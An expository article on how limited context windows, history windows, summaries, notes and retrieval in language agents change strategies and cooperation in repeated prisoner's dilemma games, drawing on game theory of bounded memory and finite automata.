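# Context length and memory compression in long repeated interactions between language agents

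## Repeated games, language agents and the context window

A repeated game is an interaction that the same players go through many times, so each can base the next choice on what the others did before. Game theorists use repeated games to explain how self-interested parties come to work together without a court or contract to enforce cooperation. A shopkeeper who expects the same customers next week has more reason to weigh goods honestly than a seller passing through town. This explanation depends on memory, because customers who forget who cheated them will not know to shop elsewhere, and a seller who knows they forget can cheat without losing their business.

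A language agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and carrying out the actions the model requests. Researchers now have such agents play repeated games with each other. The model can take in only a limited amount of text per call, so when an interaction exceeds that limit, the program has to drop part of the history, shorten it or store it elsewhere. How it does this can determine whether a betrayal in an early round still affects how the agents play later.

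### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns A more either way, and the same holds for B, so two players who meet once and care only about their own payoff earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated.

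Repetition changes this because a defection now can cost something later. Write δ for the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the present one. Suppose both players cooperate until somebody defects, and from then on both defect for good, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. A player who breaks the peace gains 5 − 3 = 2 at once. In every later round that player earns 1 where cooperation would have brought 3, a loss of 2 each time. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which comes to δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation therefore pays as long as

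2 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, that is, δ ≥ 0.5.

At δ = 0.5 the game lasts two rounds on average, so even a short shared future is enough to sustain cooperation when the punishment for defecting never ends. Games long enough to strain an agent's memory have a much higher δ (0.998 for an average of 500 rounds), so impatience is unlikely to be the reason cooperation fails in them.

This calculation fails if the players know which round is the last. Defecting in that round has no later consequences, so both players defect, which leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. The calculation also shows only that cooperation can last, because two players who always defect have no reason to change either.

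Reciprocity means making one's own cooperation depend on the partner's past cooperation. It includes retaliation (defecting in response to a partner's defection) and often forgiveness (returning to cooperation afterwards). Reputation is what others believe about an agent because of its past conduct, including its conduct toward third parties.

The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and it won both. It punishes defection less severely than permanent punishment does, so it sustains cooperation only if players expect to interact for longer. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperating gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. The gain of 2 must not exceed the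 expected loss of 3δ, so δ must be at least two thirds. An accidental defection also disrupts cooperation between two tit-for-tat players. Each keeps copying the other, so they take turns exploiting and being exploited, and their average payoff drops from 3 to 2.5.

These strategies differ in what an agent must remember. Tit-for-tat requires only the last round. Grim trigger requires knowing whether anyone has ever defected, but the defection may have happened hundreds of rounds earlier. Reputation-based strategies require a record of interactions the agent may not have taken part in.

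### What the model has of the past

A language model keeps nothing between calls. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a function that takes one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns another, with the agent program having to construct the input again for the next call. In a repeated game, the program might send the rules, some account of the earlier rounds and a request for a move. The model can retaliate in round 200 for a defection in round 12 only if that input contains some trace of round 12.

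The history is the full record of every player's actions in all past rounds. The memory state is all the information about the past that an agent has available when it chooses an action, and the program surrounding the agent largely determines what it contains.

The context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can process in one call. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, everything in the request counts toward this limit, including instructions, messages and tool results. The model's output also counts, including the reasoning it writes before it answers. On recent Claude models, that reasoning stays in the input of later calls by default, so an agent's long reasoning about one move counts again in every later round. If the input alone exceeds the window, the service rejects the request.

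Leading commercial models now normally have context windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. TrustList, a software directory, lists the same figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra* for the successor that OpenAI released in November 2026. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but only 500,000 for Claude Opus 4.8, half of what developers get when they call that model directly. Models that people run on their own machines often have smaller windows. For example, Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *KVMEM* that Qwen3.6-27B takes 256,000 tokens.

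### When a game outgrows the window

Whether context length limits a repeated game depends on how much text each round adds. A bare line such as "Round 37: you cooperated, partner defected" takes about 20 tokens, including formatting. At that rate, 500 rounds take about 10,000 tokens, or 1% of a million-token window, and the window could hold about 50,000 rounds. An experimenter who shows agents only the last ten rounds of such a game is choosing to do so, since the full record would fit.

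Agents that talk to each other and reason before each move fill the context window faster. If messages and reasoning take 1,500 tokens a round and all of it stays in the input, a million-token window fills in about 670 rounds. The table shows roughly how many rounds fit under several limits, ignoring the space the rules take up. Its last row is a default threshold at which one of Anthropic's services starts to summarize.

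| Limit | Tokens | Rounds at 20 tokens | Rounds at 1,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window of recent Claude models | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 670 |
| Maximum input of GPT-6 Astra | 922,000 | 46,100 | 610 |
| Window of Qwen3.6-27B | 256,000 | 12,800 | 170 |
| Default trigger of an Anthropic compaction service | 150,000 | 7,500 | 100 |

An agent that does other work between rounds has even less space in its context window. Chai and colleagues note that file reads, logs, edits and discussion alone can exhaust 200,000 tokens in a realistic coding project.

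### Four ways of handling a past that no longer fits

The simplest remedy is a history window, in which the program shows the agent only a fixed number of the most recent rounds. Tirmazi and colleagues list ready-made versions, including a setting in OpenAI's Assistants interface that keeps the latest N messages and a LangChain function that can discard the oldest. With a window of ten, a defection stays in the agent's input for ten rounds and then disappears. The rule is easy to state, and the partner can predict it.

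Compaction replaces the agent's accumulated text with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model, so that work can continue. A sentence such as "the partner has cooperated in most rounds" may replace a record of hundreds of moves. Chai and colleagues express the loss using C(H), the summary of a history H. Since a summary is shorter than its source, two different histories can have the same summary, C(H₁) = C(H₂), and an agent that has only the summary cannot tell them apart. For example, the partner may have defected in round 12 in one history and never defected in the other.

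An agent can also keep notes, which the program shows it again in later rounds. A note can hold an exact count ("two defections, rounds 12 and 41") and survive many rounds unchanged. But the agent has to write it down at the time, before it knows whether the fact will matter. For work that spans several sessions, Anthropic advises developers to design these records so that an agent starting a new session can quickly see where the work stands.

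Retrieval keeps the original text in a store outside the context window. At each step, a program ranks the stored passages by their relevance to the current situation and copies the best matches into the input, so the agent can recover details that a summary omitted. The weak point in a game is the search, because a request to choose a move in round 601 contains little that would lead the program to round 12 unless the agent already suspects that something happened there.

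Developers combine summaries with history windows. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a mode that summarizes older turns and keeps the most recent ones word for word.

### How deployed agents compact

By 2026 commercial agents usually handled long conversations by summarizing them. Tirmazi and colleagues examined the code of Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent, and found that when the token count passes a threshold somewhat below the context window, the program sends the whole conversation to the model with a fixed instruction to summarize it. The summary replaces the conversation, and new messages accumulate after it until the count passes the threshold again. The second summary is made from the first summary and the messages since, so it cannot recover anything the first left out. Codex displays a warning that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

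Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor carry their summaries forward in much the same way. Claude Code first tries measures that take less compute, such as shortening bulky tool outputs. According to Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*, developers using Docker's agent can have a smaller model write the summary, in which case the agent acts on memories that a different model wrote. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex leaves the user's earlier instructions in place when it summarizes. An agent may therefore lose less of a game if the rounds arrive as user messages rather than as tool results.

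A reset is any removal of the older record from an agent's context, whether or not a summary replaces it. How often resets happen in a game depends more on the threshold that triggers them than on the size of the context window. Tirmazi and colleagues give 95% of the window as a typical threshold. Inspect, the agent-testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), offers developers several methods, and UK AISI's *Compaction* gives a default of 90% for the model provider's own method. Other settings are much lower. Anthropic's *Compaction*, an earlier guide, has a default of 150,000 tokens, and the code example in OpenAI's compaction guide uses 200,000. At 1,500 tokens a round, a 150,000-token threshold causes a reset about every hundred rounds, so a game that would just fit into a million-token window has about six resets.

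OpenAI's version also makes such games harder to study because the compacted item is encrypted and OpenAI does not intend people to read it. An experimenter can observe how the agent plays after a reset but cannot check what information the summary contains about the partner.

Agents often keep the full transcript on disk and could summarize it afresh for each query, but Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that this would be expensive and slow. At Claude Fable 5's rates of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, condensing 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary costs $8 for reading and $5 for writing, or $13 per query. At about 65 tokens a second, writing each summary takes some 26 minutes.

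The example is on the expensive side. A 2,000-token game summary would take about half a minute to write and cost ten cents. Providers also charge much less for rereading recently processed text (a tenth of the normal rate for GPT-6 Astra). Reading the record would still cost up to $8 a round. A harder problem comes later, when the transcript outgrows the context window and the model can no longer read all of it in a single call.

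### Decline before the limit

Model quality can decline well before the context window is full. Anthropic states that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, an effect developers call context rot, and gives this as a reason to compact early, but it provides no figures. Tirmazi and colleagues use the term "effective context window" for the point at which the decline becomes unacceptable, which is often far below the official size. They also cite an earlier finding by Liu and colleagues that accuracy drops when the relevant passage is in the middle of a long input, as a defection in round 300 would be in a 600-round record.

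Recent measurements also suggest that giving a model its full history can hurt performance, though they don't isolate length as the cause. Yang and colleagues built a method that selects parts of the history for each new request, and compared it with giving the model everything. They tested two fairly small open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, on 100 programming problems whose requirements emerge over several turns. Accuracy was 19.8 points higher with selected history for one model and 41.2 points higher for the other. The method always keeps the user's messages and drops much of what the model wrote earlier, so part of the gain may come from removing the model's own mistaken attempts. On a second set of tasks, involving whole code repositories, the method cut the history roughly in half and quality stayed about the same.

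Chai and colleagues report a contrasting result, in which access to earlier material helped by a small margin. With Qwen3.8-27B on long software tasks, a system that could restore the model's processed record of earlier work succeeded 48.4% of the time, compared with 43.8% for compaction alone.

These tests all concern code, not repeated games, so the sizes do not carry over, but the complication does. An agent that reads 600 full rounds may overlook a defection explicitly recorded in its context, while an agent with a short history window may respond more accurately to the rounds it sees. If agents cooperate less when an experimenter lengthens the record, they may have more defections to punish, or they may be reading the longer record badly.

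## What a limited memory does to a strategy and to the game

An agent that loses part of the record can keep playing a repeated game, but with fewer strategies. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2018) gives the usual definition of a strategy as a rule that assigns an action to every finite history. A round of the prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways, so a strategy needs a move for each of 4 possible histories after one round, 16 after two and more than a million after ten. An agent that cannot tell two of these histories apart has to respond to both in the same way.

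### Memory state and effective game

Write h for a history and M(h) for the agent's memory state after it. M covers everything that happens between the full record and the model's input, such as cutting, summarizing or note-taking. The agent's move depends on h only through M(h), so it can play a strategy σ only if

σ(h) = σ(h′) whenever M(h) = M(h′).

The effective game has the same players, payoffs and continuation probability as the original, but each player can choose only strategies that meet this condition for its own M. With a ten-round history window, for example, M(h) lists the last ten rounds. Once a defection drops off that list, it can affect the agent's choices only through the later moves it led to.

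A language model may summarize the same history differently each time, in which case M(h) is a random draw. It may also choose its moves at random, in which case σ(h) is the probability that it cooperates. The condition still applies, because the agent's behavior can depend only on its current memory state.

Most agent programs build each memory state from the previous one plus the latest rounds, as Codex does when it summarizes an earlier summary together with newer messages. Under such a rule, if two histories lead to the same memory state and the same rounds follow, their memory states remain identical to each other for the rest of the game. A program can separate the histories again by summarizing the full transcript afresh, but this takes more computation.

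### Strategies as machines

A memory state with an updating rule works like a finite automaton, a simple model of computation. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) had players choose such machines instead of strategies. Each machine has a finite set of states, including a starting state. One rule gives the move for each state, and another gives the next state from the current state and the partner's move. The table shows the machines for tit-for-tat and permanent retaliation.

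| Strategy | State | Move | Next state if partner cooperates | Next state if partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Friendly (start) | Cooperate | Friendly | Hostile |
| Tit-for-tat | Hostile | Defect | Friendly | Hostile |
| Permanent retaliation | Peace (start) | Cooperate | Peace | War |
| Permanent retaliation | War | Defect | War | War |

Rubinstein measured the complexity of a strategy by the number of states in its machine. Both strategies in the table have two states, and unconditional cooperation has one. A strategy that punishes a defection for exactly three rounds and then forgives needs at least four states, one for cooperating and one for each round of punishment.

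Kalai and Stanford (1988), in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, reached the same number with a definition that doesn't mention machines. They count the different ways a strategy can continue after every possible history. Tit-for-tat can continue in two ways. It cooperates and then copies if the partner has just cooperated, and it defects and then copies if the partner has just defected. Kalai and Stanford observe that this count always equals the number of states in the smallest machine that can play the strategy. Complexity in this sense is the number of situations a strategy has to tell apart. Storing which of n situations holds takes log₂ n bits, so tit-for-tat needs one bit.

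Even a summary of a few hundred words can hold far more than these quantities. The last ten rounds have 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories, so recording both players' moves takes only 20 bits. An agent that forgets a betrayal therefore usually had room to record it but used the space for something else.

### Four strategies under limited memory

Tit-for-tat needs only one bit of memory, the partner's last move, which any history window includes. Compaction can interfere only if it removes the latest round, so tit-for-tat still works if the program keeps recent turns word for word.

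An agent that sees only the last round can still retaliate permanently, even for an offence hundreds of rounds back, if it sees its own move as well as the partner's. The rule is to cooperate only if both players cooperated in the last round. If the partner defects in round 12, the agent defects in round 13 because of the partner's move, in round 14 because it sees its own defection in round 13, and so on, even though it can no longer see the original offence.

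With a window of ten rounds, an agent that sees only its partner's moves can't retaliate permanently. If the partner defects in round 12 and then cooperates, the agent retaliates for ten rounds, from 13 to 22. In round 23 the window shows ten cooperative moves, so the agent cooperates again. An experimenter who leaves out the agent's own moves to save a few tokens therefore also changes the game.

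An agent playing the one-round version can't tell whether its last defection was a punishment or a mistake, so one slip of its own also ends cooperation for good. A language model that reads "you defected, your partner cooperated" may instead conclude that it owes the partner something and start cooperating again. Its own defection can stand in for a memory of the partner's offence only if the model treats it as a reason to keep defecting.

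The strategy "defect for good from the third offence on" needs a counter with four values: none, one, two, and three or more. A fixed window of recent rounds cannot replace the counter, even if it shows both players' moves. Suppose the window covers ten rounds, and compare a history in which the partner defects in rounds 1 and 50 with one in which it defects in rounds 1, 2 and 50. The agent cooperates through round 50 in both, since the count does not reach three before then. When it chooses its move for round 51, it sees nine rounds of mutual cooperation and one defection in both histories. The strategy cooperates in the first history and defects in the second, so no rule based on the window can play it. The same problem arises with any longer fixed window if the gap between the early defections and the last one is long enough.

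*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) gives another example of a strategy that no window of recent rounds, however long, can play. The player punishes a defection in the first round forever, but forgives any later one as soon as the partner cooperates again. The player must therefore remember the first round for the whole game, which an automaton can do with only a few states. Ben-Porath's general point is that an automaton lets a player choose which information to keep, whereas a window keeps whatever is recent. Notes and summaries also let a language agent choose what to keep, though this helps only if it chooses well.

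Cumulative reciprocity condenses the entire history into one number. *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) defines d as the partner's defections so far minus the player's own. The player cooperates as long as d does not exceed a tolerance Δ, so it can update d after each round and discard everything else. By Rubinstein's measure the strategy is infinitely complex, since d can grow without limit in an endless game. In a game of 500 rounds, d has 1,001 possible values, which take about ten bits and fit in a few tokens of text. For a language agent, updating d correctly every time matters more than storing it, and ordinary program code does this more reliably.

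The tolerance keeps accidental defections from setting off the retaliation they would cause between two tit-for-tat players. Li and colleagues derive a formula for the long-run cooperation rate when two players use the same Δ and each move goes wrong with a fixed probability. For Δ = 2, it gives 98.8% cooperation when 1% of moves go wrong and 88% when 10% do. Two players who always intend to cooperate would reach 99% and 90%.

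They also compared the strategy with human play. Pairs of people played a prisoner's dilemma for at least 20 rounds, and in one version the computer reversed 10% of their choices. In that version, cumulative reciprocity was the only one of eight tested strategies that correctly predicted all 20 choices of a substantial share of participants. Without the errors, all eight predicted equally well. However, the screen showed participants in every round how often each player had cooperated so far, which gave them the totals the strategy needs. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people would keep the count unaided.

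### The argument that compression destroys cooperation

A common worry about compaction is that agents who forget will stop cooperating. Written out, the argument has these steps:

1. A player who cares only about its own payoff resists the temptation to defect only if defecting now makes the partner treat it worse later.
2. The partner's later treatment can depend on the present move only through the partner's memory state.
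3. Compaction gives some different histories the same memory state.
4. Therefore defecting now has no later cost, and the player defects.

Step 3 is true of long games. An exact record of 500 rounds takes 1,000 bits, so any smaller memory state must merge some histories. Step 1 holds for the players in the theory, but language agents may cooperate for other reasons, including their training. Step 2 holds only if "memory state" is read broadly, as the agent's continuing defections showed.

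The conclusion in step 4 does not follow, however, because it requires compaction to merge a history in which the player defected with the matching history in which it did not. Merging other histories does no harm. Permanent retaliation depends only on whether a defection has occurred, so it works exactly as before if a summary replaces the whole record with a correct statement of whether that has happened.

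Kalai and Stanford's results support this objection in general terms. The results concern equilibria in which no player can gain by changing strategy at any point in the game. Finite machines can produce nearly the same payoffs as any such equilibrium, while leaving no player able to gain more than a small amount by switching. Players can thus do almost as well without unlimited memory, provided they choose suitable machines.

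Even an unreliable memory can be enough when the punishment is severe. Suppose a defection leaves a trace in the partner's memory with probability p, and the partner then defects forever. If no trace remains, cooperation continues. Defecting still gains 2 at once, but the loss of 2 in each later round now comes only with probability p. Cooperation pays as long as

2 × p × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, that is, p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

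For a game that lasts 500 rounds on average, p needs to be only about 0.002, so a partner who forgets 99 defections out of 100 would still deter defection. If the punishment lasts one round, as with tit-for-tat, the possible loss is 3 in total instead of 2 in every later round, and p has to be at least two thirds. Forgiving strategies therefore need a more reliable memory than harsh ones. Harsh strategies are more vulnerable to summaries that record a defection that never happened, because one such mistake ends cooperation permanently.

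Chai and colleagues point out that a program compacts its context before it knows which details will matter, and the objection does not remove this difficulty. It is serious in software work, where a later step may need any line of any file. A player with a fixed strategy has an easier task, because it makes the same decision every round and knows in advance which facts it needs. A player using cumulative reciprocity, for example, can discard everything except d. But a language agent that has no fixed strategy and reasons afresh each round is closer to the software case. In round 300 it may need to know whether the partner apologized in round 40, a detail the summarizer had no instruction to keep.

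### How the effective game differs from the original

#### Strategies become unavailable

A fixed window removes the third-offence rule from the game, along with other strategies, including some that would exploit a cooperative partner. Removing strategies can therefore increase or decrease cooperation.

Rubinstein found that the possible outcomes depend greatly on whether players merely have limited memory or also prefer to use less of it. When he only required players to use finite machines, a wide range of outcomes remained possible, including steady cooperation. He then assumed that players prefer a smaller machine whenever it earns the same payoff. Two players who both use permanent retaliation never enter the War state, so each can delete it and lose nothing. But once the threat is gone, the partner can defect without being punished. Rubinstein concluded that steady cooperation cannot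 be the outcome if players may replace their machines at any stage of the game. He compared this to institutions that decay when nobody uses them.

Summaries may decay in the same way. After 200 peaceful rounds, a model told to write briefly may drop a rule such as "if the partner ever defects, defect from then on". This is an analogy, not a proven result about language models, but developers can easily guard against the problem by putting the rule in the fixed instructions, which compaction leaves unchanged.

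Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, required only that neither player could gain by choosing a different machine at the start. Cooperation then becomes possible again, because the players can use their punishment states at the beginning of the game. Each machine defects for a few rounds, then cooperates, and returns to the beginning if its partner defects. Neither player can delete the punishment states, because the machine needs them to play the opening rounds.

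*Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a strategy with the same structure. The player keeps an index that starts at 0 and rises by one, up to a threshold, whenever both players make the same move. A mismatch lowers the index by one, or resets it to 0 if it was at the threshold. The player cooperates only when the index is at the threshold, so two such players defect for a stretch and then cooperate.

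In a version of the dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, the strategy is an equilibrium if the threshold is at least c/(b − c). This is because a player who defects gains c once, then loses b − c in each round the index takes to climb back. With b = 5 and c = 4, the threshold must be at least 4, so the player needs five states. A rule that looked back over the same four rounds would need a response for each of 256 sequences of play.

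Hernández and Solan instead assume that each state in a player's machine lowers that player's payoff, and that players may choose their machines at random. Almost any division of the gains from cooperation then becomes possible as the reduction per state approaches zero. The players first demonstrate that they can punish, then go through a long sequence of arbitrary moves, and finally cooperate by reusing some of the states from that sequence. Neither can guess which states the other is reusing, so a deviation is likely to set off a punishment. Whether penalizing memory destroys cooperation therefore depends on how players choose their strategies and on what they know about each other's.

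#### The players' information diverges

In the textbook game both players know the full history, so each can work out what the other will do next. A fixed history window preserves this if both players know its length, since each can reconstruct what the other sees. Summaries don't preserve it, because one agent's summary may mention a defection in round 12 that the other's omits. When the first agent punishes that defection, the second sees an unprovoked attack. Game theorists call this situation private monitoring, and it makes a game considerably harder to analyze.

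#### The round count disappears

If both players know that round 500 is the last, backward induction leads them to defect in every round. Limited memory can prevent this. Against a partner who always cooperates, a machine that cooperates for 499 rounds and defects in the 500th needs 500 states, because the partner's behavior gives no clue to the round number. An agent with no trace of the round number has to treat round 500 like every earlier round of mutual cooperation. If its partner responds to any defection by defecting forever, the agent can be sure of defecting in round 500 only by defecting from the start, which earns 5 + 499 = 504 points instead of the 1,500 from cooperating throughout.

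Ben-Porath credits Abraham Neyman with proving that limits on complexity, even very generous ones, allow cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends this to other two-player games. It covers machines with enough states to count every round, as long as the limit on one player's states grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game.

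A language agent needs only nine bits to store which of 500 rounds it is in. If it has lost count, a program that prints the round number before each move, such as "round 487 of 500", restores the count and the temptation to defect at the end. Two experiments with the same history window can therefore effectively be different games if only one of them displays the round number.

### Whether an agent knows its own limit

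The theory of automata assumes that somebody chooses the machine with full knowledge of its limits. Ben-Porath suggests thinking of players with unlimited abilities who carry out their strategies on limited devices, such as computers. Hernández and Solan compare the machine to an employee whom an employer trains and then sends out to negotiate. Developers who deploy language agents are in a similar position, because they can decide before the game that every summary must include a count of defections, even if the agent itself does not take its memory limits into account.

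An agent that chooses its own strategy during play needs to know that its memory is limited. If the program shows it only the last ten rounds without mentioning earlier ones, it may think the game is ten rounds old, or, if it sees no defections, conclude that the partner has never defected. An agent that knows about the window can treat the partner's earlier conduct as unknown, or keep a tally in its notes if the program allows them. Both agents have the same strategies available, so the effective game is formally the same. But they are likely to choose different strategies, so a paper that omits what its agents were told about the window leaves out something that probably affected their play.

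Deterrence also depends on what a player believes its partner will remember. A player that thinks its partner remembers everything has a reason to cooperate, even if the partner has forgotten earlier rounds. If it expects a reset to erase its defection, it may defect even though the partner's summary would have recorded it. The standard analysis avoids this problem by assuming that players' expectations about each other are correct in equilibrium. Language agents' expectations may be wrong, especially when a different model writes the summary and neither player has read that model's instructions.

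## Reciprocity and punishment with only the most recent rounds in view

Game theorists have studied history windows for decades under the name bounded recall. A strategy has bounded recall of length K if it prescribes the same move after any two histories whose last K rounds are identical. Neyman's survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* describes two versions of this idea in the literature, one in which players look only at each other's recent moves and one in which they also look at their own. An experimenter makes the same choice when deciding whether a line in an agent's window reads "partner defected" or "you cooperated, partner defected".

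### A punishment that ends

An agent that sees a single past round, including its own move, can retaliate permanently, but then one mistake ends cooperation for good. A punishment that ends avoids this. Suppose that two players cooperate, that both defect for K rounds after either of them deviates, and that both then return to cooperation. With the payoffs used so far, a deviation gains 2 at once and costs 2 in each of the K punishment rounds, so cooperation pays as long as

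δ + δ² + … + δᴷ ≥ 1.

A single round of punishment (K = 1) would require δ = 1, a game that never ends, so it would not deter defection. The condition is δ ≥ 0.618 for K = 2 and δ ≥ 0.544 for K = 3. As K grows, the threshold falls towards 0.5, the value for permanent retaliation.

A window of K rounds is enough to carry out this punishment. For K = 2, the rule is to defect if either of the last two rounds had exactly one defector, and otherwise to cooperate. The table shows play under this rule after A defects alone in round 12. Each pair of letters gives A's move and then B's, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

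| Round | Last two rounds in the window | Rule prescribes | Moves played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | CC, CC | Cooperate | DC |
| 13 | CC, DC | Defect | DD |
| 14 | DC, DD | Defect | DD |
| 15 | DD, DD | Cooperate | CC |
| 16 | DD, CC | Cooperate | CC |

By round 15 the offence is no longer in the window. In both visible rounds the two players defected, so their moves match and both treat the punishment as complete.

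A threat deters only if the players would carry it out. Game theorists therefore require that no player could gain by departing from the strategy after any history, including histories that would never arise if everyone followed it. Strategies that meet this requirement form a subgame perfect equilibrium. To check the rule above, suppose B cooperates in round 13 instead of defecting. B earns 0 instead of 1, and the new mismatch extends the punishment through round 15. If B cooperates in round 14, it also loses 1, and the punishment lasts through round 16. The same holds for A, so neither player gains by cooperating during the punishment. For δ of at least 0.618, neither gains by defecting when the rule calls for cooperation. These cases cover every possible window, so the rule gives a subgame perfect equilibrium at those values of δ.

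Tit-for-tat almost always fails the same test. If A defects once by mistake, the two players then take turns defecting, and B's payoffs alternate between 5 and 0. If B ignores the mistake, both cooperate and B earns 3 every round, which is better for B when δ is above two thirds. But tit-for-tat deters defection only when δ is at least two thirds, so except at exactly two thirds, a player patient enough to be deterred would also rather not retaliate. Under the two-round rule, A defects too, so B's best reply is to defect.

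The rule works only if the players distinguish a punishment from a new offence. Suppose each agent instead defects whenever its partner defected in either of the last two rounds. When A defects in round 12, B defects in rounds 13 and 14. A counts B's defection in round 13 as an offence and defects in round 14, and both defect from then on. Two agents that follow a prompt to "punish any defection for two rounds" could end up this way. An agent whose window omits its own moves cannot apply the correct rule, because it cannot see which rounds were mismatches.

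### What a longer window adds

In the table below, the window is as long as the punishment. The last column assumes that each player's move goes wrong 1% of the time and that both players see the moves actually made.

| K | Lowest δ that deters defection | Cooperation rate with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None below 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 0.618 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.544 | 93% |
| 5 | 0.509 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.5002 | 81% |

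The cooperation rates follow from the probability of a mismatch. Both players always intend the same move, so a mismatch occurs when exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.98%. They intend to cooperate only if the last K rounds contained no mismatch, which happens with probability 0.9802ᴷ.

The lower threshold matters little in long games. At δ = 0.998, a defector who gains 2 points already loses almost 4 from two rounds of punishment, and a ten-round punishment mainly increases the losses from accidental defections. Li and colleagues' running tally of defections does better at the same error rate, with 98.8% cooperation.

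A longer window helps deter defection if defecting is more tempting or punishment is milder. After K rounds of mutual defection, players with a K-round window see nothing else, so they must either resume cooperating or defect forever. A temporary punishment can therefore last at most K rounds, and it deters defection only if the gain from defecting is less than K times the loss per punishment round. If the payoff for mutual defection were 2.8 instead of 1, each punishment round would lower a player's payoff by only 0.2, and the players would need a window of more than ten rounds.

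### What players can achieve with a finite window

Mutual cooperation is one of many possible outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee an average payoff of at least 1 by always defecting. According to the folk theorem, a group of results in game theory, sufficiently patient players with unlimited memory can reach any combination of average payoffs possible in the game, as long as each player gets more than 1. This includes lopsided arrangements. For example, if A always cooperates and B defects every third round, A gets an average of about 2 and B about 3.67.

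In *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem*, Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2011) credit Robert Aumann with suggesting that limited memory would reduce the number of these equilibria, but they show that it mostly does not. The difficulty is that players must be able to tell from recent rounds alone whether someone has deviated and, in larger groups, who it was.

#### Storing the past in the moves

If players have many possible moves, a single round of memory can be enough. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009), in *Repeated games with one-memory*, prove the folk theorem for one-round memory in games with rich sets of actions, such as amounts of money. Suppose two players decide each round how much to contribute to a joint project, and each would strictly lose by deviating from their strategy. Their strategies can then be adjusted slightly without giving either player a reason to deviate, so the players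 can contribute slightly different amounts after different histories. A contribution of 49.97 instead of 50 might indicate that a defection occurred long ago. A player who sees only the latest round can infer the state of the whole game from it, and these small differences barely affect the players' payoffs.

With two players, the result also requires that both can be subject to the same punishment. The 2009 paper gives examples of payoffs that players can reach with full memory but not with one round of memory. In some games with few actions, even very patient players cannot reach any efficient outcome with one-round memory. The prisoner's dilemma above is not one of these games, because permanent retaliation requires remembering only one round.

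Language agents often exchange messages as well as moves, and a message could carry a record in the same way. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this works, because an agent can write a false record without penalty, whereas a wrong contribution in the theorem leaves the player worse off.

#### When two moves are all there is

When players can only cooperate or defect, a longer window does not by itself solve the problem. Barlo and colleagues give an example in which two players take turns exploiting each other, for an average of 2.5 each, and threaten permanent defection after any deviation. This works with full memory and enough patience. Suppose instead that the players see a fixed number of recent rounds, and that the oldest visible round contains a deviation but all later rounds look correct. The threat requires both to defect. But if it is A's turn to be exploited, A can cooperate while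 B defects, which looks exactly like the agreed pattern. The deviation then drops out of the window, and the alternation resumes. A gives up 1 point by cooperating in that round, then averages 2.5 a round.

If play resumes whenever the window looks like this, the problem moves one round back, because a player can then profit by producing that window. Applying the same fix to each earlier round eventually removes the punishment from every history, so nothing deters deviation. The problematic histories arise only after several mistakes in a row, but subgame perfection requires equilibrium play after every history, and language agents may well make such mistakes.

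Barlo and colleagues solve the problem with what they call signal sequences, fixed patterns of moves that the players repeat at regular intervals and that no player can fake alone. For two players taking turns, the cycle could start with two rounds of mutual cooperation and one of mutual defection. A then defects alone for ten rounds, and B for the next ten. Each earns 57 points in 23 rounds, or 2.48 a round, close to the 2.5 from strict alternation. Both continue as long as the window contains the opening signal followed by the correct moves. Otherwise they defect until the window contains only mutual defection, then restart the cycle, much as in the two-round rule.

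A player under punishment cannot fake the signal, because moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation requires both players. The signal also has to contain two cooperative rounds. If it had only one, a player whose turn it was to defect alone could cooperate instead and go unpunished, because the result would look like the start of a new cycle.

In groups of three or more, players also have to work out whom to punish. In another example by Barlo and colleagues, a group of three punishes a player with a round in which that player plays β and the other two play α. If the punished player plays α instead, the round is α, α, α, whoever is being punished. A player can keep doing this until the window contains only such rounds and no longer shows whom the group was punishing. Whatever the strategy prescribes for that window, at least two of the three players would prefer it to their own punishment.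 No finite window prevents this if the strategy only switches between one normal pattern and one punishment per player.
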